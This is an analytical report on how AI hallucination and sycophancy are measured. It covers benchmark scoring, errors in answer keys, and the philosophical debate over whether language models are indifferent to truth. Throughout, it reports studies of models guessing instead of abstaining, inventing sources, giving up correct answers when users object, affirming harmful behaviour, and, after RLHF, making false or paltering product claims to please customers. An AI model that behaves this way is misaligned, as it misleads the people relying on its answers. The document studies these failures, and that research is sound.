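The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, which is easy to mistake for the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions. The first gets 80 right and declines 10, so its hallucination rate is 10/20, or 50%. The second gets 20 right and declines 70, so its rate is 10/80, or 12.5%. But only one in nine of the first model's answers is wrong, compared with one in three of the second's. A model can therefore get a low rate by declining often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a model with only 1.7 billion parameters as having the third-lowest rate.

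How well the score reflects the truth depends on the publications behind the answer key and on the grader, and either can let a false answer pass. In one example from the grader's instructions, the key gives a man's height as 1.73 metres and the grader is to accept "1.75".

### What the Intelligence Index rewards

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15%. Accuracy counts for 10% and non-hallucination, meaning one minus the hallucination rate, for 5%. If c is now the share of questions a model gets right and h its hallucination rate, the benchmark contributes

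$$10c+5(1-h)$$

points out of 15. A model that refused everything would still get 5 points. If a model attempted everything and its answers were all simply right or wrong, its hallucination rate would be 100%, and it would need to get more than half of the questions right to beat the model that refused.

For a model deciding whether to guess or abstain on one more question, guessing raises the expected contribution if the chance of being right is above

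$$\frac{1}{3-2c-h}$$

For a model that has made no errors, this threshold is 38% if it answers 20% of the questions correctly, 50% if it answers half correctly and 71% if it answers 80% correctly. Compared with the benchmark's own score, the weighting therefore encourages weaker models to guess more readily and stronger models to be more cautious.

Under this formula, even a correct answer lowers the contribution when it replaces an abstention, if h is greater than 2(1 − c). For example, a model with 80% right, 10% wrong and 10% declined has a hallucination rate of 50% and earns 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 points. If it then correctly answers one percentage point of the questions it had declined, its hallucination rate rises, because the 10% it gets wrong is now a larger share of the 19% it doesn't answer correctly. Its points fall slightly, to 8.1 + 2.37 = 10.47. The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2,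 is in this range, with 79% right and a main score of 67. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one always raises the contribution.

Other parts of the Index give models less reason to abstain. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of HLE that counts for 10% of the Index, scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, and a model that declines a Terminal-Bench task fails that task's tests.

Some of Artificial Analysis's other evaluations penalize falsehoods more severely. In a benchmark of legal work that it built with Harvey, a document that meets every marking criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Decision Index for models that choose from fixed options and give each a probability. The index mostly uses the rule that Damani and colleagues used in training, which is correctness minus the squared error of the stated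 confidence. On the index's scale, a right answer given with certainty scores 100, a wrong answer given with certainty scores 0, and a wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 50.

### Errors in the answer keys

Penalties for wrong answers make errors in the answer key more harmful, because a true answer that contradicts the key loses a point instead of earning nothing.

HLE's questions are hard to check because few people know enough to answer them. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

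Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole set in *HLE-Verified*, a project at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some revisions corrected only an answer's explanation, which graders do not use, so not all of the 73% of questions that were revised or left unsettled had wrong answer keys. Among the questions that failed the first check, 36.8% of those in mathematics and 38.2% of those in biology and medicine had invalid keys.

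One faulty answer key was for a question about speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The question asked what the acceptance rate would be if both models were the same. In theory it is exactly 1, but the key gave "less than 1" because small rounding differences on real hardware can cause a rejection. Models therefore lost the mark for giving the theoretical answer and earned it for repeating the question writer's mistake.

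GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the problem or the answer. On the full text-only set, it rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, and other models gained similar amounts. The errors had lowered the scores of all seven models in the main comparison but had barely affected their order.

Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models to help find faults, which could have biased their corrections toward answers that models tend to produce. Human experts made the final decisions, but Alibaba also develops some of the models in the comparison.

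Physicists found similar problems in their own field. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers reviewed six benchmarks. Most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong were marked that way because of a faulty key, a grading error or an unclear question. After corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, though the experts also excluded some flawed questions, so the two figures do not cover quite the same set.

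Reviewing answers marked wrong is a good way to find right answers that a grader rejected. These studies may miss some wrong answers that a grader accepted, because this kind of review is less likely to find them.

Errors in an answer key can change a ranking when some models share them and others do not. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90. A model that gives the key's wrong answer to five of those ten questions and the true answer to all the others scores 95, although it is less accurate. This could happen if the second model had learned from the same faulty textbooks as the people who wrote the key, or had seen the key itself.

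Benchmark developers do correct their questions. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety removed errors reported through a bug bounty in April 2025, and have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. When Artificial Analysis adopted it in October 2026, the company also revised erroneous questions in AA-Omniscience and switched to a corrected version of the physics benchmark CritPt.

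### Human votes and style

Arena needs no answer key, so it can cover requests that have no single right answer. The site turns users' votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one that a user will prefer the higher-rated model's response.

Whether accuracy raises a model's rating depends on how many voters notice it. Suppose one model is right and its rival wrong in 10% of comparisons, and the two are equally accurate in the rest. The rival writes in a more appealing style and wins 55% of the votes from people who see no difference in accuracy. If half of the voters notice the rival's errors and vote against it, the more accurate model wins 47.8% of comparisons and trails by about 16 rating points. If every voter notices, it wins 50.5% and leads by about 3 points.

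Preference data suggest that style can have effects of this size. Raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample, for example, favoured lists. In Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment, training a model on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users also led people to accept more wrong answers. Neither result measures how often Arena's voters choose a false reply over a true one.

Arena's operators can partly correct for style by adding it to the Bradley–Terry model:

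$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma\big(r_A-r_B+\gamma\,(z_A-z_B)\big)$$

Here r is a model's rating, z measures a feature of its reply, such as length or the amount of formatting, and γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The ratings then estimate how the models would compare if their replies had the same length and formatting. The operators introduced this kind of correction in 2024, and several models changed rank.

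Such a correction covers only the features that someone has measured, and a confident tone is harder to count than words or headings. It can also remove credit for some real quality, because a longer reply may contain more correct information.

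## Error rates and guessing in deployed systems

If a model wrongly gives Edith Marlow's birthday as 2 June, the mistake alone shows only that it lacks the right date. It may have learned the date from a newspaper misprint, as a person reading the same paper would have. Three behaviours are better evidence that a model puts a plausible answer ahead of an accurate one: answering when it could have recognised that it didn't know, dropping a right answer because the user objects, and inventing a source to support what it has written. Researchers have measured all three in models that the public uses.

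### Guessing on AA-Omniscience

On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October results for several models on version 1.1 of the benchmark. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader. The shares of wrong answers and the two figures marked "about" are calculated from the benchmark's formulas.

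| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4–5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |

OpenAI's newest models guess about as often as Anthropic's. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra must have answered at least 12% of all the questions incorrectly, though only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate.

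The news report *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes its figure to AA-Omniscience, but Artificial Analysis gives 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon, the Google model released a month earlier. Voss probably confused the two models. By coincidence, 4.2% is close to the share of all questions that Carbon got wrong, which many readers would take "hallucination rate" to mean.

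### Why accurate models still guess

In an earlier pair of results, the more accurate model also guessed more. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on the older version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra got 63% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 51%, while Argon got 50% right and had a rate of 15%. Out of every 100 questions, Astra gave about 13 more right answers than Argon and 11 more wrong ones. Their main scores were almost equal, at 43 and 42. A user who wants as many right answers as possible would prefer Astra, while one who cannot check the answers might prefer Argon.

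A model can have a high hallucination rate even if it answers only when it is likely enough to be right. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, it is sure to get 70 right, has a 60% chance on each of another 20, and has no chance on the last 10. Its main score is highest if it answers the first 90. On average, it would then get 82 right and 8 wrong, which gives a score of 74 (82 minus 8) and a hallucination rate of 44% (8 of the 18 questions it didn't get right). Declining the 20 doubtful questions as well would cut the hallucination rate to zero but lower the score to 70.

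Rates around 50% are therefore compatible with a sensible policy of answering whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. A rate above 90% is harder to explain this way, because the model would have to be badly overconfident, giving its answer a probability above 50% on nearly every question it got wrong. Otherwise, it would have to be guessing.

Other experiments can distinguish these cases, though the benchmark cannot. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed, which cut its wrong answers by about two-thirds. So for most of its errors, GPT-5's own answers gave a usable sign that they were unreliable, but by default it answered anyway. In the remaining errors, it gave the same wrong answer both times, as it would with a memorised misprint.

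### Changes during 2026

The spread between models was wider in June 2026. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) quotes hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last figure means that DeepSeek's model declined to answer only about one in seventeen of the questions it could not answer correctly.

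OpenAI's rate fell sharply over the summer, from 86% for GPT-5.5 to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but rose again with GPT-6.2. Google went further toward caution with Argon than any other leading developer, and its later model Carbon was slightly less cautious but ten points more accurate. Anthropic's rates seem to have risen, from 36% for Opus 4.8 to 50% for Opus 5.5. Developers evidently know how to make a capable model decline to answer more often, but not all of them have chosen to.

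Small differences between the June and November results mean little, because the benchmark changed in October. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and revised faulty ones, which lowered the main score by two points on average. The same changes lowered GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate from 51% to 50% and Argon's from 15% to 4%.

The blog post attributes the high rates to size, arguing that very large models learn to always have an answer. It supports this with one programming question put to two models, and developers have not disclosed the sizes of several of the models. Within the GPT-5 family, however, larger models hallucinated less on HalluHard, a benchmark of long answers. The hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5.

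### Invented support in long conversations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models invent support for their claims. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources inline for factual claims.

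For the first three subjects, the grader picks up to five cited claims from each response and looks up the sources. It opens the full text, including PDF files, whereas the search-based checkers that developers have used as rewards rely on search-engine snippets. A claim fails if its source does not exist as cited or does not support it. In one example, a response correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrongly described the benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time. For programming, a response fails if it uses any package or function that does not exist.

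| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These were leading models at the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better. Web search helped a great deal on research and medicine, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law with it, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at programming.

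On the research questions, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 did worse because it cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 could have limited its claims to what it had managed to read, but about half of them went beyond that.

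These percentages measure missing support, so they overstate how often the models said something false. The legal grader rejects a reference if any detail is wrong, including the page number, and rejects a claim that the source only partly supports. A true statement can fail on either ground. The grader's verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched those of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. That comparison covered only about 120 claims, all of them on research questions.

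The instruction to cite everything also matters because it requires page references, which a model without web access can give only from memory. Such a model could instead respond that it is unable to verify the source, which the grader does not count as a hallucination, but most of the models usually produced a citation.

Error rates in law, research and medicine were also higher in later turns of a conversation than in the first, partly because models repeated earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. In programming, the error rate fell from turn to turn, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

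More reasoning helped some models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% without reasoning and 25.7% at the highest setting, although it did worse at the middle setting than at the low one. Opus 4.5 did about equally well at every setting. Its answers cited more sources as its reasoning increased, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

### Unknown names and half-known ones

Fan and colleagues then tested more directly whether models can detect when they lack the information to answer a question. They wrote 350 short questions, some about things that don't exist and others about real but obscure things. For artworks and research papers, both kinds of question used the same wording. One question is about the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another is about which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by Aisha K. Belmonte; both the work and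 the artist are invented.

Models tended to decline questions about invented works and papers, and to guess on questions about obscure real ones. They seem to detect when a name is entirely unfamiliar, which counts against the idea that they will always make up an answer when they don't know one. Fan and colleagues attribute the guesses to traces that obscure works leave in the training data, which are enough to make a work look familiar but too little to supply the answer. A guess then has some chance of being right, and most scoring rules reward it.

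On this account, a model would probably decline to answer a question about a surveyor who never existed. It would be more likely to guess about Edith Marlow if its training data included her name in several places but never her date of birth.

GPT-5.2 declined to answer far more often with reasoning than without it, especially on the obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. How well a model uses its ability to detect gaps in its knowledge evidently depends on how its developer trained it.

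### Easy questions and everyday ones

Error rates depend heavily on the questions, so a developer can truthfully report a very low one. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of about 1% for the GPT-5 models on LongFact, even without web search. LongFact tests long answers about well-documented topics. With search, GPT-5 answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which is close to the highest achievable score because about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are probably wrong. But on HalluHard, the same generation of models failed on most of their claims.

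Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots on questions closer to ordinary use than those about obscure artworks or page numbers in court reports. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

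Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the sensitive questions. The most common faults were subtler: chatbots presented outdated rules or figures as current, and several gave a single answer for the whole UK when asked about rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

An outdated figure reflects a limit of knowledge. Presenting it as current is a separate failing, because a model can allow for the fact that its training data ends at some date and that rules change. The inconsistency mentioned in the report's title is more significant. If a chatbot gives different answers on Sunday and Monday while the fact stays the same, something other than the fact determined at least one of them. Because the tests used only 22 questions, they are better at identifying kinds of failure than at measuring how common each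 one is.

New false claims are harder for chatbots. In August, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false stories then circulating online, both before and after publishing its articles about them. Multiple models gave misinformation both times. Before publication, a model might have found only the false story. Afterwards, a correction was online, so a model that still repeated the story had either not searched for a correction or not given it enough weight.

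### Giving way to the user

Sycophancy is easier to separate from ignorance, because researchers can keep the question the same and change only what the user says or who the user is. If the answer changes, the difference is due to the user, since the facts stayed the same. This is not always a fault, because what a person says can be evidence.

Suppose a model is 95% confident in its answer, or odds of 19:1, and a user is three times as likely to object when the answer is wrong as when it is right. After an objection the odds should fall to 19:3, so the model should still be 86% confident and keep its answer. If it had been only 60% confident, the odds would fall from 3:2 to 1:2, and it should change its answer. A model that treats objections as evidence will give up low-confidence answers much more readily than high-confidence ones.

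Most models do not follow this pattern. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes tests of 13 open models from five families at different points in training. When the user objected and named an alternative, most of the models trained further after pretraining gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

The same tests separated two behaviours with different origins. After pretraining alone, every model already deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked sources by reliability in the same order as the later versions trained from it. Models could plausibly learn this from text prediction, since a claim from a reliable source usually predicts the text that follows. Abandoning an answer because the user objected was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every model after further training. Some of those models evidently had only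 supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, so the reward for agreement in preference training cannot be the whole cause.

Previous conversations with a user can also make a model more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) reports tests that used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. A stored profile of the user raised agreement the most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added context had nothing to do with the user, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, so part of the effect may come from the prompt's length alone. Most sycophancy tests start from an empty conversation, so they would miss both effects.

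Advice about personal conflicts usually has no answer key, but researchers can still measure how readily models approve of what users did. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford ran nearly 12,000 prompts about social situations through 11 leading models (Fortune, 2026). The models often affirmed users' choices even when the users had described harmful or illegal behaviour (Stanford University, 2026). In another part of the study, people who received a single affirming reply about their own bad behaviour became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the conflict. This is sycophancy in a broader sense than endorsing a false belief, and the findings do not show that the same models would misstate a date to please someone.

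### Training models to be warm

Training a model to be friendly can make it less accurate, even when nobody rewards it for agreeing with users. In 2025 Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher at the University of Oxford fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to reply more warmly and empathetically. They tested the models on factual questions, medical questions and common false beliefs. The warm versions made more errors than the originals, with error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on some tests. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially if the user had expressed sadness.

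The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general ability, so the training had not simply damaged them, and they had presumably retained the relevant facts. Fine-tuning the same models to be cold did not produce a similar rise in errors, which suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, was responsible. The experiment used models that are now old, and it does not show that warmth must reduce accuracy when developers train a model for both.

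### Weaknesses that have faded

Findings about language models go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and compared its level at the end of September 2026 with the original. Twenty-two findings had expired, meaning that a fifth of the original effect or less remained. Another 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had grown stronger.

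The most striking improvement is the decline in invented references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did.

This result is compatible with HalluHard's high rates. A model writing a short literature review can choose which works to cite, so it can keep to well-known ones. HalluHard tests specific, often obscure material and includes a check of what the source says. Queen and Zou themselves classify hallucinations in niche subjects and invented software packages as weakened rather than expired.

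They also found that models' tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged had expired. The tests of open models found this tendency in every model with further training, but both findings may be right, because the studies tested different models and an effect can expire in the overall trend while remaining strong in individual models. A model that withstands the challenge used in an older study might also give way to a longer argument. Developers also know the famous tests and may have trained models to pass those in particular, in which case test results would improve faster than the behaviour the tests are meant to measure.

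Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception no longer held, and sycophancy as a whole has not grown. The only one that strengthened is the narrower finding that models adjust their praise for a piece of work to match how much the user says they like it. This is harder to correct than giving way on a fact, because no answer key gives the right amount of praise.

Another of the three strengthened findings is that language models used as judges favour their own writing, a preference that is now stronger than when researchers first reported it. A judge with this bias could give a false answer a higher score because it resembles the judge's own writing.

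## Whether these systems are indifferent to truth

### The liar and the bullshitter

A model that guesses a birthday when it could decline to answer behaves like a person who doesn't care what the truth is. Harry Frankfurt described such people in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, and Ed Batista's blog post *On Bullshit* (2020) reprints several of its key passages. According to Frankfurt, a liar must think he knows the truth, because he sets out to say something else. He therefore takes account of the facts as he understands them, as an honest speaker does. The bullshitter "does not care whether the things he says describe reality correctly". He says whatever suits his purpose, whether or not it is true.

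Suppose three neighbours of Edith Marlow all believe that she was born on 14 March, and a stranger asks them for the date. The honest neighbour answers 14 March. The liar wants to mislead the stranger and answers 2 June. The bullshitter wants to seem like a close friend of hers and gives the first date that comes to mind, which is also 2 June. If all three had believed that she was born on 2 June, the honest neighbour would have said so and the liar would have had to pick another date, but the bullshitter would still have said 2 June.

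Frankfurt also writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about what he is up to, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. But elsewhere he says the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are", a line quoted in Reitsma's *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (2025). The difference matters for machines because trying to deceive seems to require intentions, while indifference may not.

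### The argument that language models are bullshitters

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead people about its agenda and "soft" if the speaker merely lacks concern for the truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, but they think whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on disputed questions about whether a program can have intentions.

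In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) makes a similar case about RLHF. He argues that raters reward answers for being helpful, fluent and polite, so the model learns to sound as if it knows. He calls this "structural indifference" and says it requires no intention to deceive.

Neither paper sets out its argument as a list, but together they rely on something like this:

1. A speaker bullshits by making assertions without regard for whether they are true.
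2. Training rewards a language model for text that is likely or that people like, and never for truth.
3. The model encounters the world only through people's words and reactions, which do not put it in touch with the facts.
4. A system trained this way does not learn to track the truth, so its true statements are by-products.
5. Its internal states have the function of producing convincing text, not of representing how things are.
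6. The model's assertions aim at whatever training rewarded.
7. Therefore a language model bullshits whenever it makes an assertion, even a true one.

Premise 2 is true of next-word prediction. It is true of preference training only when raters cannot or do not check the answers. It is false for rewards from proof checkers and forecasts, and mostly false for answer keys. The argument is therefore strongest against pretraining and preference training with unchecked answers.

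Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, doubts that a lack of attitudes is enough even for soft bullshit. The wind has no attitude to truth either, but nobody accuses it of bullshitting when it makes a "shhh" sound in the trees. She proposes a definition that doesn't mention attitudes, under which a system bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true.

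In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, although she knew of no such event. It responded with a story about a 1992 garden party. In November it replied to the same question that there was no record of such an incident, though other users could apparently still get invented stories. On Fisher's definition, a model bullshits when it just generates likely words, but not when it first checks its answer against an outside source, even a poor one.

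### Comparing belief with assertion

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure indifference to truth. Their main experiment used a simulated shop in which a chatbot helped a customer choose among three products. The chatbot had a list of each product's features, but the customer could see only the prices and asked for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers varied whether the list showed the cheapest product as having that feature, lacking it, or neither.

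They tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Chatbot's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the last row, because the chatbot had the correct information in its prompt.

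The researchers also asked the model directly, in a multiple-choice question, whether the product had the feature. They took the probability of "yes" as its belief, p. Another language model read the reply to the customer and recorded the claim, y, as 1 if the reply asserted that the feature was present and 0 if it denied this. The Bullshit Index measures how weakly the two are correlated:

$$\text{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

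Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs when the claim is "true" and when it is "false", $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are "true". An honest speaker has a correlation near +1 and a consistent liar has one near −1, so both have an index near 0. A speaker whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs has an index near 1. A model that sincerely repeats a misprinted birthday also gets a low index, because the index compares claims with the model's beliefs rather than with the facts.

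RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

### What the index can show

A high index doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignores its beliefs. Suppose its beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims that a feature is present whenever its belief exceeds some threshold. The belief then completely determines the claim, but the index still rises as the threshold falls:

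| Threshold for claiming the feature | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 |

Some of the increase after RLHF could therefore come from a lower threshold. Liang and colleagues' results fit this, since RLHF raised the frequency of explicit claims most where the model's belief was low. The claims still depended on the facts. Llama-3-8b claimed the feature more often when it was present than when it was absent, by 76 percentage points before RLHF and 30 points after. A shop assistant who promises a feature that he thinks is 10% likely to be there is reckless, but his beliefs still affect what he says.

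The measure of belief has weaknesses too. It is an output of the model, so RLHF could have changed it. The multiple-choice question offered only "yes" and "no", even when the list did not specify the feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that single-token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

They also report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on BullshitEval, their set of 2,400 scenarios in which a model plays roles such as a car salesperson. These figures are harder to interpret because the analysis used only scenarios whose prompt told the model about a drawback, such as engine misfires, and checked whether the model disclosed it. The model presumably believed nearly all of these statements, so its measured belief would hardly vary, making any correlation with it unstable. Leaving out a drawback is also different from asserting something false.

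In the shop, RLHF made paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, both more common and more harmful. In one example, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The trained model recommends the cheapest one, whose filter type is unspecified, as an option that "may meet your requirement", and praises its price and bagless design. Liang and colleagues count paltering as bullshit. But someone who palters deliberately has to know which truths to mention and which to leave out, so on Frankfurt's account he is closer to a liar.

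The experiment does show that RLHF can make a model's assertions depend less on what it has been told. The reward came from the immediate satisfaction of customers who could not see the features, so a false promise could please them as much as a true one. The result therefore applies much less to rewards from people who can check the model's claims.

### Answers that depart from measured beliefs

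Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a model that appeared completely indifferent to the truth but was not. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each proposed conclusion followed from the premises. The model answered "yes" every time, although only half of the conclusions followed.

The model answered "yes" to everything because it always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", but the margin tended to be wider when the conclusion was valid. In a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the wider margin 89% of the time. A linear probe on the model's internal states ranked such pairs correctly 96% of the time. Moving the threshold for answering "yes", without changing anything else, raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples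 in the prompt had almost the same effect.

A larger model in the same family, with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.8% when it could answer freely, partly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no". It scored 94.3% when the researchers restricted it to those two words.

To test for real ignorance, Villuri and colleagues also described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended up at a given position. For long paths, neither the margins nor a probe distinguished right positions from wrong ones much better than chance, so the model apparently had not worked out the answer. For short paths, the probe did noticeably better than the margins (0.70 against 0.59, where chance is 0.50), which suggests that the model had some information that its answer did not reflect. All the models in these experiments were small and open-weight.

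*BrokenMath* (2025) reports a test of whether models that try to prove false theorems believe them. When asked to prove the opposite of each false statement, Qwen3-4B tried to do so in 97.7% of cases, so the instruction determined which side it argued for. But the test did not measure what the model believed, and a model with no view about a theorem might also attempt whichever proof the user requested.

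*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examines the internal states of reasoning models while they consider a user's wrong suggestion. Researchers could use the states at the end of each sentence to predict how strongly the model favoured the right answer over the user's. They suggest that the model probably suppresses the right answer, but this remains a conjecture, because a model could also lean toward the user's answer by treating the suggestion as evidence.

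Even a well-calibrated model can state a claim with more certainty than its internal confidence supports. DeVilling imagines a model that is 60% confident that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712 but states it as a fact. Readers get no warning that about 40% of the statements the model makes at that level of confidence are false.

### Whether training without a truth reward can produce truth-tracking

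One reply is to deny premise 4, that a system trained without a reward for truth does not learn to track it. Natural selection rewards reproduction, not truth, but it produced animals that can see the edge of a cliff. Similarly, next-word prediction can lead a model to distinguish true statements from false ones, because true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones.

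The reply succeeds against the general claim about pretraining, except for misconceptions that are widespread and consistent. It establishes less against the claim about preference training. The shop experiment suggests that the trained models could still identify the right answer when asked directly, while telling customers something else. A model that tracks the truth internally may still be bullshitting if that information doesn't affect what it asserts, since Frankfurt's bullshitter may also know the facts and pay no attention to them.

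### Reward and goal

A reward makes some responses more likely, but the model need not represent the reward or try to obtain it. A child whose parents praise her for honesty may grow up to value it, and tell the truth when nobody is there to praise her. This reply denies premise 6, that a model's assertions aim at whatever training rewarded.

DeVilling's argument depends on that premise. He writes that a system "whose reward function is indifferent to truth is already bullshitting". But if raters can recognise true answers and like them for that reason, a model could earn the same reward by learning to report what it has good evidence for or by learning to please people. The reward alone does not determine which it learns.

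The reply applies to every training method, because a reward is always distinct from the behaviour it produces. However, it shows only that the behaviour cannot be inferred from the reward, not that any model aims at truth. It also applies to rewards for being right, since a model may learn to earn them by triggering a fault in the checker. In the shop, Llama-3-8b did learn to make pleasing claims, so an argument about what the reward could have produced does not clear that model of indifference to truth.

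### The function of an internal state

Philosophers who hold teleological theories of mental content, such as Ruth Millikan, explain representation in terms of function. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because pumping helped earlier hearts survive and be copied. Similarly, a state inside an animal can represent a predator if that kind of state was useful because it matched the presence of predators. On this view, a model's internal state could have the function of representing a fact if training kept the state because it matched the fact. This contradicts premise 5, that the model's states function only to produce convincing text.

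Hicks and colleagues use a similar idea to support the charge of hard bullshit. They argue that training selected ChatGPT for imitating human speech, which gives it something like an intention to pass as a normal conversational partner. But parts of a system can have different functions from the whole. A camera's function is to take pictures, while its light meter's function is to measure light. A model that imitates well-informed writers may likewise need parts that track what those writers know.

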